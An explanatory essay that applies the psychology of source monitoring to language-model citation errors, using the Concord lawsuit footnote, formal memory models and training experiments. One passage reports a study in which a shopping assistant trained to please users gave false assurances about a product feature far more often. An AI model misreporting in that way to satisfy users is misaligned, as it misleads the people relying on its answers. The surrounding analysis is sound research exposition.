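# Source attribution failures as an explanation of factual errors in language models

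## How people judge where a memory came from, and where language models keep information

Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where a piece of information came from, such as who told it to you, whether you read it or heard it, and whether something happened or you only imagined it. People often remember information correctly but misjudge its source, and psychologists attribute many false memories to these errors. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes that look similar. They attribute real findings to the wrong authors, merge the contents of two documents, and cite works that don't exist.

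One well-documented example comes from a lawsuit that Concord and other music publishers were pursuing against Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2025. Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen had filed a declaration that dealt partly with sampling error. One footnote, quoted in *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025) on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, credited Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel with an article in *The American Statistician* titled *A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data*. No such article exists, but the link beside it opened a real one, *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

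Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, explained the error to the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. According to the declaration, a colleague had found the article with a Google search, and Dukanovic had then given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The article did support Chen's proposed relative margin of error of 25%, since McGrath and Burke recommend between 10% and 50% for rare events. The same round of formatting also changed another source's title from *Computing Necessary Sample Size* to *Sample Size Estimation*, and added the word "Lower" to the name of a company, Windward Environmental. The legal team opened the link, checked that the article supported the claim, and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed all of these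 errors.

A person who remembered what McGrath and Burke had found but credited someone else with it would have made a misattribution, in which the content is real but the source is wrong. Claude may have made the same kind of error by mixing up the right names with others, or it may never have had the right names and filled the gap with ones that sounded right. The footnote would look identical either way, so telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the human error works and where a language model keeps its information.

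### Memories without labels

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most later research on the subject uses. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people remember what they wrote with a chatbot's help, still calls it the dominant theoretical account. The framework holds that people work out where a memory came from using the features that come to mind, because a memory does not normally come with a tag such as "dream", "newspaper" or "my sister".

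Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, group the features of a memory into context (such as where and when), sensory detail (such as colour or pitch), meaning and emotion, and what psychologists call cognitive operations. Cognitive operations are traces of the thinking that went on at the time, such as the effort of working something out or forming a mental picture. In their example, if you remember how a news story sounded but have no images to go with it, you will probably conclude that you heard it on the radio and didn't see it on television.

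That conclusion is an inference, and it can be wrong. Memories of real events contain more sights, sounds and places on average than memories of imagined ones, but some dreams are remembered more vividly than some real events. As Johnson and Mitchell point out in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, the features of memories from different sources overlap, so remembering always involves comparing what comes to mind with what one expects memories from each source to be like.

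People usually do this weighing quickly and without noticing. Researchers call this heuristic judgement, and an example is deciding that an event happened because the memory has plenty of visual detail. Sometimes people use slower, systematic judgement, which draws on other memories and reasoning. Johnson and Mitchell describe someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. That person has to weigh the vividness of the memory against Frank's absence. People can also use outside evidence. Garrison and colleagues give the example of a train ticket, which might make you more confident that you took the trip. People tend to use systematic judgement when a mistake would have consequences, and rarely use it for everyday remembering. Zindulka and colleagues note that when the features are too alike to separate two sources, people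 rely on cruder cues, such as how familiar an item seems or how easily it comes to mind.

One consequence of the framework that matters for language models is that the same process produces both correct and incorrect attributions. Johnson and Mitchell call this a basic tenet. The process is a judgement based on imperfect evidence, and it is usually correct.

A mistake about source can also become a mistake about fact. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, people heard a list of words such as *thread*, *haystack* and *sharp*, and later remembered hearing *needle*, which was not on the list. Johnson and Mitchell suggest that the listeners had thought of *needle* while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. In a 1973 experiment, people who had heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he broke it. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues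 found in 1978 that people sometimes remembered details from an interviewer's questions as part of the event. In each case, people made a false statement about what had happened by attributing something they really had thought or heard to the wrong source. This pattern makes the framework a tempting explanation for factual errors in language models.

### Outside, inside, and between the two

*Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) divides judgements about source into three kinds, according to what the person has to tell apart.

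External source monitoring means distinguishing one outside source from another, such as whether a picture appeared on the left or right of the screen, or whether Chris or Alex told you a joke. Internal source monitoring means distinguishing between two things that both came from you, such as a sentence you spoke aloud and one you only said in your head, or turning off the stove and just thinking about doing it. Reality monitoring means distinguishing what came from you from what came from outside, such as whether you or someone else spoke a sentence, or whether you dreamt an event or saw it.

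Reality monitoring is the oldest of these ideas. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed it in 1981 to explain how people tell memories of thoughts from memories of perceptions, and why they sometimes can't. The 1993 framework later included it as one case of a more general account, though it does seem to be a distinctive one. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, tested college students in small groups and found that telling their own contributions from other people's was easier than telling two other people's contributions apart. This held whether the students were fairly free in what they came up with or constrained by specific cues. Raye and Johnson took this as a sign that memories from inside and outside differ in characteristic ways. For example, a memory of your own idea tends to include traces of the thinking that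 produced it, while a memory of something you heard tends to include the speaker's voice.

Reality monitoring is harder when imagined events resemble perceived ones. Garrison, Bond and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard the imagined words if they had imagined them in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

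People also mistake their own imaginings for perceptions more often than the reverse, which psychologists call an externalization bias. One proposed reason is that people assume they would remember coming up with something themselves, so when they don't, they attribute it to someone else by default. The opposite mistake can lead to inadvertent plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which someone remembers another person's idea but presents it as one they have just thought of.

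### How one error can arise at three points

Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give the example of raving about a new restaurant to the friend who told you about it. Everything you say about the restaurant may be correct. You remember the information but not its source, which can happen in more than one way.

Suppose she told you about the restaurant over the phone while you were answering an email. You stored its name and the dumplings, but you barely stored her voice and the phone call, or you stored them without linking them to the restaurant. Psychologists call this linking *binding*, and memory for a whole event depends on it, because remembering her voice doesn't help you work out who told you about the dumplings unless the two are linked. This is a failure at encoding, when the memory forms. Johnson and Mitchell report that divided attention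 at this stage increases source errors, and so does dwelling on one's own feelings instead of on what is going on. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* reports that inattention hurts memory for source more than it hurts recognition of the item, which is how you can be certain about the dumplings but not remember the phone call.

Suppose instead that you had put the email aside and listened. Three weeks later, you walk past a cinema and remember the restaurant, but not your friend's voice. This is a failure of retrieval, because the connection is still stored. If she says "I told you that when I was stuck at the airport", the whole call may come back. Retrieval can also bring up too much. Perhaps you once read a magazine piece about a different dumpling place, and now you remember its photographs along with your friend's restaurant. Mitchell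 and MacPherson discuss this as context borrowing, where details of one real event slip into the memory of a related one and make a false memory feel rich and convincing. Researchers have not settled whether the borrowing happens when people store the memory or when they recall it, so encoding and retrieval failures are harder to separate than this example suggests.

The last place the error can occur is the judgement itself. Suppose you remember only the restaurant's name, the dumplings, and a vague sense of having come across them somewhere. You quickly infer, without putting it into words, that you read about them in the magazine, because magazines review restaurants and your friend hardly ever eats out. People regularly make inferences like this. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone deciding they must have read a political statement in a left-wing newspaper because it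 fits the paper's politics. These shortcuts work well as long as the world matches expectations, but they produce misattributions when it doesn't. Haste and a low standard of evidence make the problem worse. A slower check might have given you time to recall that you cancelled the magazine in the spring.

If the magazine really had run a piece on the restaurant, the shortcut would have led you to name the right source without remembering anything about it. Raw scores mix memory for the source with guessing, so psychologists who build mathematical models of source memory estimate the two separately. Similarly, a chatbot that gets a citation right may have guessed it.

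### Where a language model keeps information

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. To get a longer answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the procedure again.

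The weights start out close to random, and training gives them their values. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually came next. For one document the penalty, or loss, is

loss = − Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

which is small where the model gave the true next token a high probability and large where it gave it a low one. From the loss, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of the small change to each weight that would most quickly raise the penalty. It then steps the other way. In practice the program handles many documents at once and averages their gradients:

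new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient

Suppose a batch holds a statistics article, a recipe and a page from a forum. The program averages their contributions into one change to a shared set of numbers, the model's weights, and nothing in that change marks which part came from the recipe. The next batch changes the same numbers again. Later stages of training, in which developers teach the model to hold a conversation and reward good answers, use other objectives but also adjust these weights.

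Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its weights, also called parameters, without consulting a document. A chatbot uses it when it answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France without searching the web. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Adewumi, Habib and colleagues, 2025) classifies false attribution as a limitation of parametric knowledge.

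The other place is the context, which is all the text the model can read as it answers. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, attached files, results from tools such as web search, and the model's own earlier replies. A chat program combines all of this into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Reading a context does not change the weights. When a conversation ends, the model loses access to what was in it unless the program saves some of the text and puts it into a later context.

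Retrieval-augmented generation uses the context to supply information that the weights lack. A search program looks for passages relevant to the user's question in a collection such as the web or a company's files. It places the best matches in the context, usually labeled with a title, number or link. The model can then draw on these passages as it writes its answer, and cite them by their labels. Most chatbots that show footnotes work roughly this way.

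How does a model read its context? In each of its many layers, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key works a bit like an index entry and the value like the material filed under it. To produce the next token, the model computes a third list, a query, from the latest position and compares it with all the keys so far:

attention to token j = softmax of (query · key j) / √d

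Here d is the length of a key, and softmax is a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. This process, called attention, lets a token draw on any earlier token in the sequence. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the system stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. In most models, the calculation also accounts for the order of tokens and the distance between them.

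A document in the context therefore has a specific location. If an article runs from token 2,000 to token 9,000, each of those tokens has its own entries in the cache, separate from those of the user's question, and attention can reach the title and authors at the start of the article. A document from training has no such location, since no region of the weights holds only McGrath and Burke's article. The training data may well have included the authors' names along with the text, and a model can learn that certain names tend to go with a certain title. But it learns this the way it learns everything else, as a regularity in which words follow which, so the attribution can be wrong like any other learned content.

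This makes the weights look like the unlabelled memory described by Johnson and colleagues, and the context more like a stack of papers on a desk. Both comparisons are loose. A person who has forgotten who told them about a restaurant may still remember a voice or a place and work out the source from that, whereas a text-trained model has to find most clues to origin in the words themselves. Papers on a desk help only if someone looks at the right one, and the attention formula doesn't force a model to use a claim's source label when it uses the claim. The entries in the cache aren't perfectly separate either, because in the upper layers each token's key and value also contain information from earlier tokens. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) found that six models always recognised a word they had just produced, which it attributed to the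 word still being in the context. This advantage disappeared when the models were tested only after a whole series of other words.

A model also uses both stores at the same time. When it has an article in its context, every token it writes depends on both the article and the weights, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which of them supplied a given name.

Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the link. If it did, the names McGrath and Burke were in the context, and Claude wrote different ones despite a label it could have used. If it did not, Claude had only the web address to work from, which contains the year 2024 and the digits 00031305, the serial number of *The American Statistician*. Claude got the journal and year right, among other things, but got the title and authors wrong, and the address contains neither. That fits an unopened link fairly well, though it doesn't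 prove one. If the link was unopened, Claude may never have had the true names to confuse with anything, and the errors in the footnote would come more from guessing than from mixing up sources.

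## What counts as a source-tracking failure

The source-tracking account is the claim that a factual error happened because a system lost, misjudged or ignored where its information came from. It is a claim about one error at a time, so it can be true of one wrong footnote and false of the next. For any given error, it consists of four premises:

1. The system holds content that came from some source, such as a training document, a web page in its context or a message from the user.
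2. Information identifying that source is missing, weak or unused.
3. The system still names a source, or treats the content as if it came from a certain kind of source.
4. The factual error would not have occurred if the system had got the source right.

A witness who mistakes a detail in an interviewer's question for something she saw, as in Loftus's experiments, fits all four premises. If she had remembered where the detail came from, she would have left it out. Another witness might never have seen the getaway car but call it blue because blue cars are common. Her statement may also be false, but she has no memory of a blue car to attribute to the wrong source.

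The account also excludes errors already in the source. A chatbot that repeats a newspaper's mistake and correctly names the newspaper has still tracked its source.

The last premise is the hardest to check, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Researchers can test it in a language model, though not in a human witness, by running the model again on the same text with one thing changed, such as a label saying that a passage comes from a novel, and seeing whether the error goes away. The test works less well when the error is a wrong author's name, because a label with the right name gives the model the answer.

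### Errors about sources and errors about the world

Suppose a chatbot reports a real finding correctly but credits the wrong researchers. Correct attribution would have prevented this error by definition, so calling it an attribution failure describes it without explaining it. An explanation would require evidence that the model got the finding from a particular document and that the information about who wrote that document was lost or went unused. Wrong names from the right field aren't enough, because a guess could look the same.

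The account can explain more when confusion about a source produces a false statement about something else. For example, a model's training data might include a novel in which a made-up herb cures malaria. If a user asks how to treat malaria and the model recommends the herb, it has reproduced the novel's claim accurately but used it as if it came from a medical text. Because the confusion is about the source rather than about malaria, it can be the cause of the false statement. This explanation can also be tested. If the model still recommends the herb when the passage is clearly labeled as fiction, something other than a missing label is causing the error.

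### Forgetting the item or forgetting the source

In a typical experiment on source monitoring, people hear some words from Anna and others from Ben, then see those words mixed with new ones and answer "Anna", "Ben" or "new" to each. Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, presented a family of mathematical models that divide such answers into the steps that could have produced them. For a word that came from source A, here Anna, the probability of the answer "A" is

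P("A") = D·d + D·(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·g

- D is the probability of recognising the word as one from the list (item detection).
- d is the probability of knowing the source of a word one has recognised (source discrimination).
- a is the probability of guessing "A" for a recognised word whose source one doesn't know.
- b is the probability of guessing that an unrecognised word was on the list.
- g is the probability of then guessing "A" as its source.

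The equation adds up three ways to reach the right answer. The person can recognise the word and know its source, recognise it and guess the source, or guess everything.

If D = 0.8, d = 0.5, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the three terms are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.02, so the person answers "A" 62% of the time. They wrongly answer "B" 22% of the time (0.20 + 0.02). The remaining 16% of answers are "new", for words the person neither recognised nor guessed to be old (0.2 × 0.8). The 62% score overstates the person's memory for the source, which they knew only 40% of the time. Of the 22 "B" answers in every hundred, 20 were misattributions of a word the person recognised.

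The next two people in the table give the same answers to Anna's words, but for opposite reasons. In all three rows, a and g are 0.5.

| Person | D | d | b | "A" | "B" | "new" | New words called old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Recognises words, loses sources | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Recognises few words, guesses freely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

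The person with high D and low d remembers nearly every word but has mostly forgotten who said it, so almost all of their wrong answers are misattributions. The person with low D recognises hardly any words to misattribute, so almost all of their wrong answers are guesses about words they didn't recognise. The two can be told apart by how often they wrongly accept words that were never on the list, which is 10% of the time for the first person and 90% for the second.

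A chatbot that rarely answers "I don't know" resembles a person who guesses freely. A test of whether it confuses who wrote which paper should therefore include papers that don't exist. If it names authors for those as readily as for real papers, its errors on the real ones are poor evidence of source confusion.

Psychologists have disputed the model's "high threshold" assumption that recognition is all or nothing. Kinchla preferred an approach based on statistical decision theory, in which evidence comes in degrees and a person decides how much is enough. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* replied that most of this criticism drew on simple yes-or-no recognition tests, and that source monitoring is more complicated. Graded evidence seems the more natural assumption for a language model, which computes a probability for every token. D and d are still useful for summarizing a language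 model's pattern of answers, as long as they aren't taken to be parts of its mechanism.

### Ignorance and failed recall

The simplest alternative to source confusion as an explanation for an error is that the model's weights don't contain the correct answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate such errors from those a model makes even though its weights do contain the answer. They found the second kind to be common across models and datasets.

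Missing knowledge seems to explain even fewer errors in newer models, at least for well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models on a benchmark built by an automated pipeline using web search. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Many errors that researchers would once have attributed to missing knowledge were failures to recall stored facts, and letting a model reason before answering corrected a substantial share of them. A recall failure is not in itself a source confusion, because someone who can't recall a name hasn't attributed it to the wrong source.

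Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, offer a practical test for whether a model has an answer available. They reword the question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the settings that control how the model picks tokens. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation and suppose that the knowledge is absent or out of reach. They used 30 rewordings and found that using about ten gave fairly stable labels.

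Rewording a request could show whether a model has the information that identifies a source. If the model names McGrath and Burke after a rewording, it had the names available and failed to use them the first time. If no rewording works, the model may lack the names, or another wording might have found them. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. Some successes could also be luck when there are few possible answers, since a Gemma model answered a typical question in the semantic illusion group correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and a Llama model in only 13%.

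The Moses question also shows that having the right information and not using it isn't enough for a source-tracking failure. People who answer "two" have missed the wrong name, but they haven't mixed up where they learned about Noah.

### Misreading, deception and indifference

A model can also misread the content itself. In the first experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, the strongest predictor of source misattribution was a reading error, in which a model substituted another word for the one it had been given. If the word on the list was *stream*, it makes little sense to ask whether the model remembers the source of *river*. Some of the apparent source-monitoring failures were therefore reading errors. A second experiment added feedback and longer lists, and reading errors became more common. They also stopped predicting a model's confidence, so low confidence could no longer serve as a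 warning.

Deception differs from all of these because the speaker has the right information and says something else. Indifference differs again, because what the speaker says has little to do with what the speaker believes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech of that sort bullshit, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a number. For a set of statements, they estimate the probability p that a model puts on each being true, using its answers to multiple-choice questions, and record whether it claims the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Then

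Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

A value near 1 means that the model's claims hardly depend on its beliefs, as measured this way, and a value near 0 means that the claims depend closely on those beliefs. In the second case, the correlation is positive if the model says what it believes and negative if it systematically says the opposite, which would be lying.

A model that has mistaken a novel for a medical text should look sincere by this measure, since it would give the same wrong answer in both formats. A model with a false belief from any other cause would too, so the index can provide evidence against source confusion but can't establish it.

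Liang and colleagues also tested an assistant that helped shoppers choose a product. The assistant had information that either showed the cheapest item lacked the feature the shopper wanted or left the matter open. They compared a Llama 3 model before and after training on human feedback that rewarded it for satisfying users. After training, false assurances that the item had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when it lacked the feature, and unsupported assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information left the matter open. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Source tracking wouldn't help with these errors, because the model contradicted a good source when the item lacked the feature, and its unsupported assurances came from no source that it could have misjudged.

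### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

Researchers often call all these errors *hallucination* without agreeing on what the word means. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

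Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that "hallucination" is a failed metaphor. A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience with nothing there to cause it, and there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Chatbots also make their mistakes when producing language, which is an action rather than a perception.

Some writers prefer *confabulation*, which in psychology means producing false content without intending to deceive or being aware that it is false. Pantsar and Fabry quote the journalist Edwards, who likes the word because it suggests filling a gap, and the psychologist Henriques, who traces chatbot errors to problems with "retrieval, source, and comprehension". Pantsar and Fabry also reject this word, because psychologists disagree about its meaning and because its narrower sense, *mnemonic confabulation*, concerns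 people who seem to remember events from their own past, which chatbots don't have.

That narrower sense does help mark where source confusion ends. Pantsar and Fabry, following the philosopher Robins, define a mnemonic confabulation as an apparent memory that has no relation to anything in the person's past, or resembles it only by coincidence. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, likewise holds that the apparent memory does not depend in the proper way on an earlier representation, so a confabulation can happen to be true. A misattribution, by contrast, begins with content that came from an actual source.

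Here, *confabulation* has its broader sense, which describes what a false statement is like but not what caused it. Source confusion could be one cause. Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, link human confabulation to failures to monitor and verify what people retrieve from memory. They plan to give people and language models misleading cues that call for source monitoring, but they have no results yet.

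The third candidate is *bullshit*. Its supporters point out that a chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, which is directed at producing convincing text rather than truth. According to Pantsar and Fabry, these philosophers distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that a model can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, calls for concepts that identify specific types of bad output instead of a blanket judgement.

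Routledge's request seems right for explaining errors. People's correct and incorrect source judgements also come from a single process, but psychologists can find out why a particular judgement went wrong. The shared process is therefore no reason to use a single word for everything a chatbot gets wrong.

Pantsar and Fabry's objection could apply to source monitoring too, since a language model has no memory of reading McGrath and Burke. But the four premises don't require an experience of reading. They require that the content depends on some text, that information about the text's origin is unavailable or unused, and that this affects the answer. Experiments can test these causal claims whether or not the comparison with human memory is a good one.

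### Does an invented reference show source amnesia?

In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) propose replacing "hallucination" with several terms from psychology. One is *source amnesia*, which in people means remembering a fact but forgetting where one learned it. For a language model, they define it as generating content without accurately recalling or acknowledging its origin.

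In the main example, LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from 2023, gave a short description of detritivores, which are animals that feed on dead organic matter. When asked for a citation for that description, it named a paper that doesn't exist and added a summary of it.

The example fits some of the premises well. The description presumably came from training text, the model named a source, and it probably had no usable record of where the description came from. But the description may never have had a single source, because textbooks, encyclopedias and school websites all explain detritivores in much the same way. People who know what a detritivore is usually can't say where they learned it, and that isn't considered a memory disorder.

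Source amnesia doesn't explain the false paper either. Someone who has forgotten where a fact came from can say so, but LLaMA-2 supplied a title and a summary. Losing the source explains why it couldn't give the true one, but not why it gave a false one. A tendency to answer when it should abstain would explain that, even in a model that never had a source to lose. Finally, Berberette and colleagues identify no mistake in the description of detritivores. The only error they identify is the reference itself, so saying that a correct source would have prevented it explains nothing.

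Their other, hypothetical example is more promising. A model trained on both medical literature and fiction answers a medical question with a mixture of the two. This has the same structure as the malaria novel, and if it happened for the reason they give, all four premises would hold. To show that, we would need evidence that the false part came from fiction, and that the model answers correctly when the fiction is marked as fiction.

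Berberette and colleagues treat *suggestibility* as a separate category. Google's Bard solved a calculus problem correctly, but when they suggested that its answer was wrong, it retracted the answer and gave an incorrect one. In people, suggestion often works through source confusion, as with Loftus's interviewer. Bard's error doesn't need that explanation, because the suggestion was in the user's latest message, and the model could have identified the source correctly and still changed its answer.

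### Five test cases

Five kinds of error put the account to work under different conditions.

- *A real claim with the wrong author.* A model correctly reports McGrath and Burke's advice on rare events, but credits it to Dutant and Staffel. The content is real, so the question is whether the model ever had the right names.
- *A reference blended from real ones.* The authors come from one article, the title from a second and the journal from a third. Each part has a source, which makes this look like a failure to keep together things that belong together. It could also be a series of separate guesses that happen to land on real names and titles.
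- *A reference to nothing real.* The detritivore paper belongs here. The account has trouble with such references because no actual source stands behind them, and a model that has learned what references look like can write one without confusing anything.
- *A right answer that cites an unused document.* Asked for the capital of Australia, a model produces "Canberra" from its weights and attaches a web page that also says Canberra. A reader who checks the page will find nothing wrong. The citation is correct but not faithful, meaning that the page supports the answer and played no part in producing it.
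- *The model's own guess treated as the user's statement.* A user asks for help with a tax form, and the model assumes that the user is self-employed. Several messages later it writes "since you told me you are self-employed" and recommends a deduction that the user can't claim. This would be a failure of reality monitoring, and it leads to a false statement about tax. The user's actual words are still in the context, so the information needed to avoid the mistake is available.

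The footnote in the Concord case doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because it cited a real article with the wrong authors and a made-up title.

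## What training keeps of where a fact came from

A model can lose track of a source only if it once had some record of it. Researchers can test how much a model retains about where its training text came from, much as psychologists have long tested how well people remember where they learned something.

### When people keep the fact and lose the source

In 1911, Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who could sometimes recall details of a story he had read to her a few minutes earlier. She denied that anyone had read her a story and said the details were just an idea that had crossed her mind. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, measured how often this happens.

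The researchers made up facts so that people could only have learned them in the laboratory. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table and told people things like "Bob Hope's father was a fireman". Later they asked what job Bob Hope's father had, and how the person knew. They mixed in questions whose answers people had learned elsewhere, such as what Al Capone did, so that "I read it in a newspaper" was always a plausible reply. If a patient guessed "fireman" the first time, the experimenter said it was wrong and gave a different answer.

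Eight patients with severe memory disorders heard each question again after one or four other questions. Twenty-four students heard 54 made-up facts in one session and took a test either 20 minutes or a week later. After a week, the students' recall had fallen to the patients' level, which allowed a fair comparison of the two groups' memory for sources. The last three columns cover only the facts that people recalled.

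| Group | Facts recalled | Named the right experimenter | Named the wrong experimenter | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, seconds or minutes later | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, 20 minutes later | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, a week later | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Schacter and colleagues call the wrong-experimenter errors *source forgetting*, because the person still knows that the fact came from the experiment. In *source amnesia*, shown in the last column, the person recalls the fact but doesn't connect it with the experiment at all. The students' source forgetting tripled over the week while their source amnesia hardly changed, so a generally weak memory doesn't explain why the patients had so much source amnesia. Healthy people might show it too after a long enough delay. As Schacter and colleagues point out, few people remember who first told them that George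 Washington was the first president.

The patients' explanations are also relevant to invented references, because they show that losing a source doesn't by itself make a person invent one. In 70% of their source-amnesic answers, the patients said that they were guessing or had worked it out. They made up a source in only the other 30%, as when one patient correctly recalled that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said she had read it in a newspaper article. The students, however, named an outside source in all 13 of their cases after a week, although some may have used "television" and "guessing" interchangeably.

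Forgetting a source can also lead people to false conclusions about other things. In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of names and later judged which names in a longer list were famous. After 24 hours, they tended to call the names they had read famous, whether or not they were, according to *Memory for Names*, a teaching page from the textbook publisher Macmillan. The names felt familiar, and people took that as a sign of fame. Anyone who remembered reading a name the day before would have had a better explanation for the familiarity. This fits all four premises of the source-tracking account, including the last, since remembering the source would have prevented the mistake.

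Macmillan's *False Fame* connects the result with the *sleeper effect* in persuasion, in which people at first reject a claim because its source is questionable but are later influenced by it. Explicitly telling people to keep track of sources can overcome both effects.

Fiction is a harder case because readers know that they are reading it. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing true and false information about the real world, then gave them a general knowledge test. Reading a claim in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was true or false, and rereading the story strengthened the effect. People knew that they were using the stories, but they also became more likely to believe that they had known the answers before the experiment, even when an answer was false and people who hadn't read the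 story rarely gave it.

In the follow-up study *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning students that the stories contained errors didn't reduce their reliance on the stories. Giving them easier stories, which should have left more attention for checking, didn't help either.

### Why predicting the next word rarely requires knowing the document

A language model's training data also mixes novels with reference works. Training rewards the model only for predicting the next token, so it gains from registering a source only where the source helps with the prediction. For a single word, the gain is

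gain = log p(word | text so far, source) − log p(word | text so far)

Suppose 100 training documents mention a small town. Fifty are guidebooks that say it was founded in 1820, and fifty are stories set there that say 1870. A model that can't tell guidebooks from stories does best by giving each year a probability of one half, for a penalty of −log 0.5, about 0.69, each time it predicts the year. If it learns to tell them apart, it can bring the penalty close to zero. Learning to tell one guidebook from another wouldn't reduce the penalty further, because they all give the same year.

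Ordinary training therefore teaches a model to detect what kind of text it is processing, but does little to teach it which document the text comes from. The model doesn't even have to store the kind of text with the fact. It can learn that 1820 is likely in text that reads like a guidebook and 1870 in text that reads like a story. A user's question about the town reads like neither, so the model could answer with either date.

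Word order makes individual documents even harder to recover. An article usually lists its authors at the top, so the model learns from it to predict the text from the names. Answering "Who found this?" requires the reverse, predicting the names from the finding. The model can learn this from other documents that describe the finding before crediting the authors, but a famous paper has many such documents and an obscure one may have none.

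### Tags that changed what a model learned

If training can teach a model to distinguish kinds of text, it might also teach the model to learn more from some kinds than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two artificial sources. A real-world equivalent would be learning more from a Wikipedia article than from a post on the message board 4chan.

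The experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people. The researchers replaced most of the people's names with random strings such as *xyz*. Short statements then linked strings to people. Each statement began with one of two tags, also random strings, which stood for two sources. If *qwerty* was a tag, the statement "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz is Cleopatra, according to the source *qwerty*.

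In the first stage, the model trained on these statements and, separately, on questions and answers about the strings. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. For example, if one linked *xyz* to Cleopatra, the answer to what *xyz* did was "Queen". Statements with the unreliable tag never agreed, so one might link *abc* to Socrates when, according to the answers, *abc* had lived in the UK. Using the reliable statements helped the model predict the answers, while using the unreliable ones made its predictions worse.

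In the second stage, the model trained only on new statements about new strings and people, some with each tag. All were true by the standard of the final test. This stage had no questions or answers, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model then answered questions about the new strings, and it did better on those whose statements had carried the reliable tag.

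Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times with new random tags, so the model can't have had any prior associations with them and must have learned the difference in the first stage. They call this *implicit meta-learning* because the model learned how to learn without training designed to teach it that. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind a string.

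The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When statements with either tag were right half the time, the tag made no difference to how well the model absorbed them. When the tags predicted the truth 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. In that case, the source's reputation mattered more than whether a statement fitted the other evidence.

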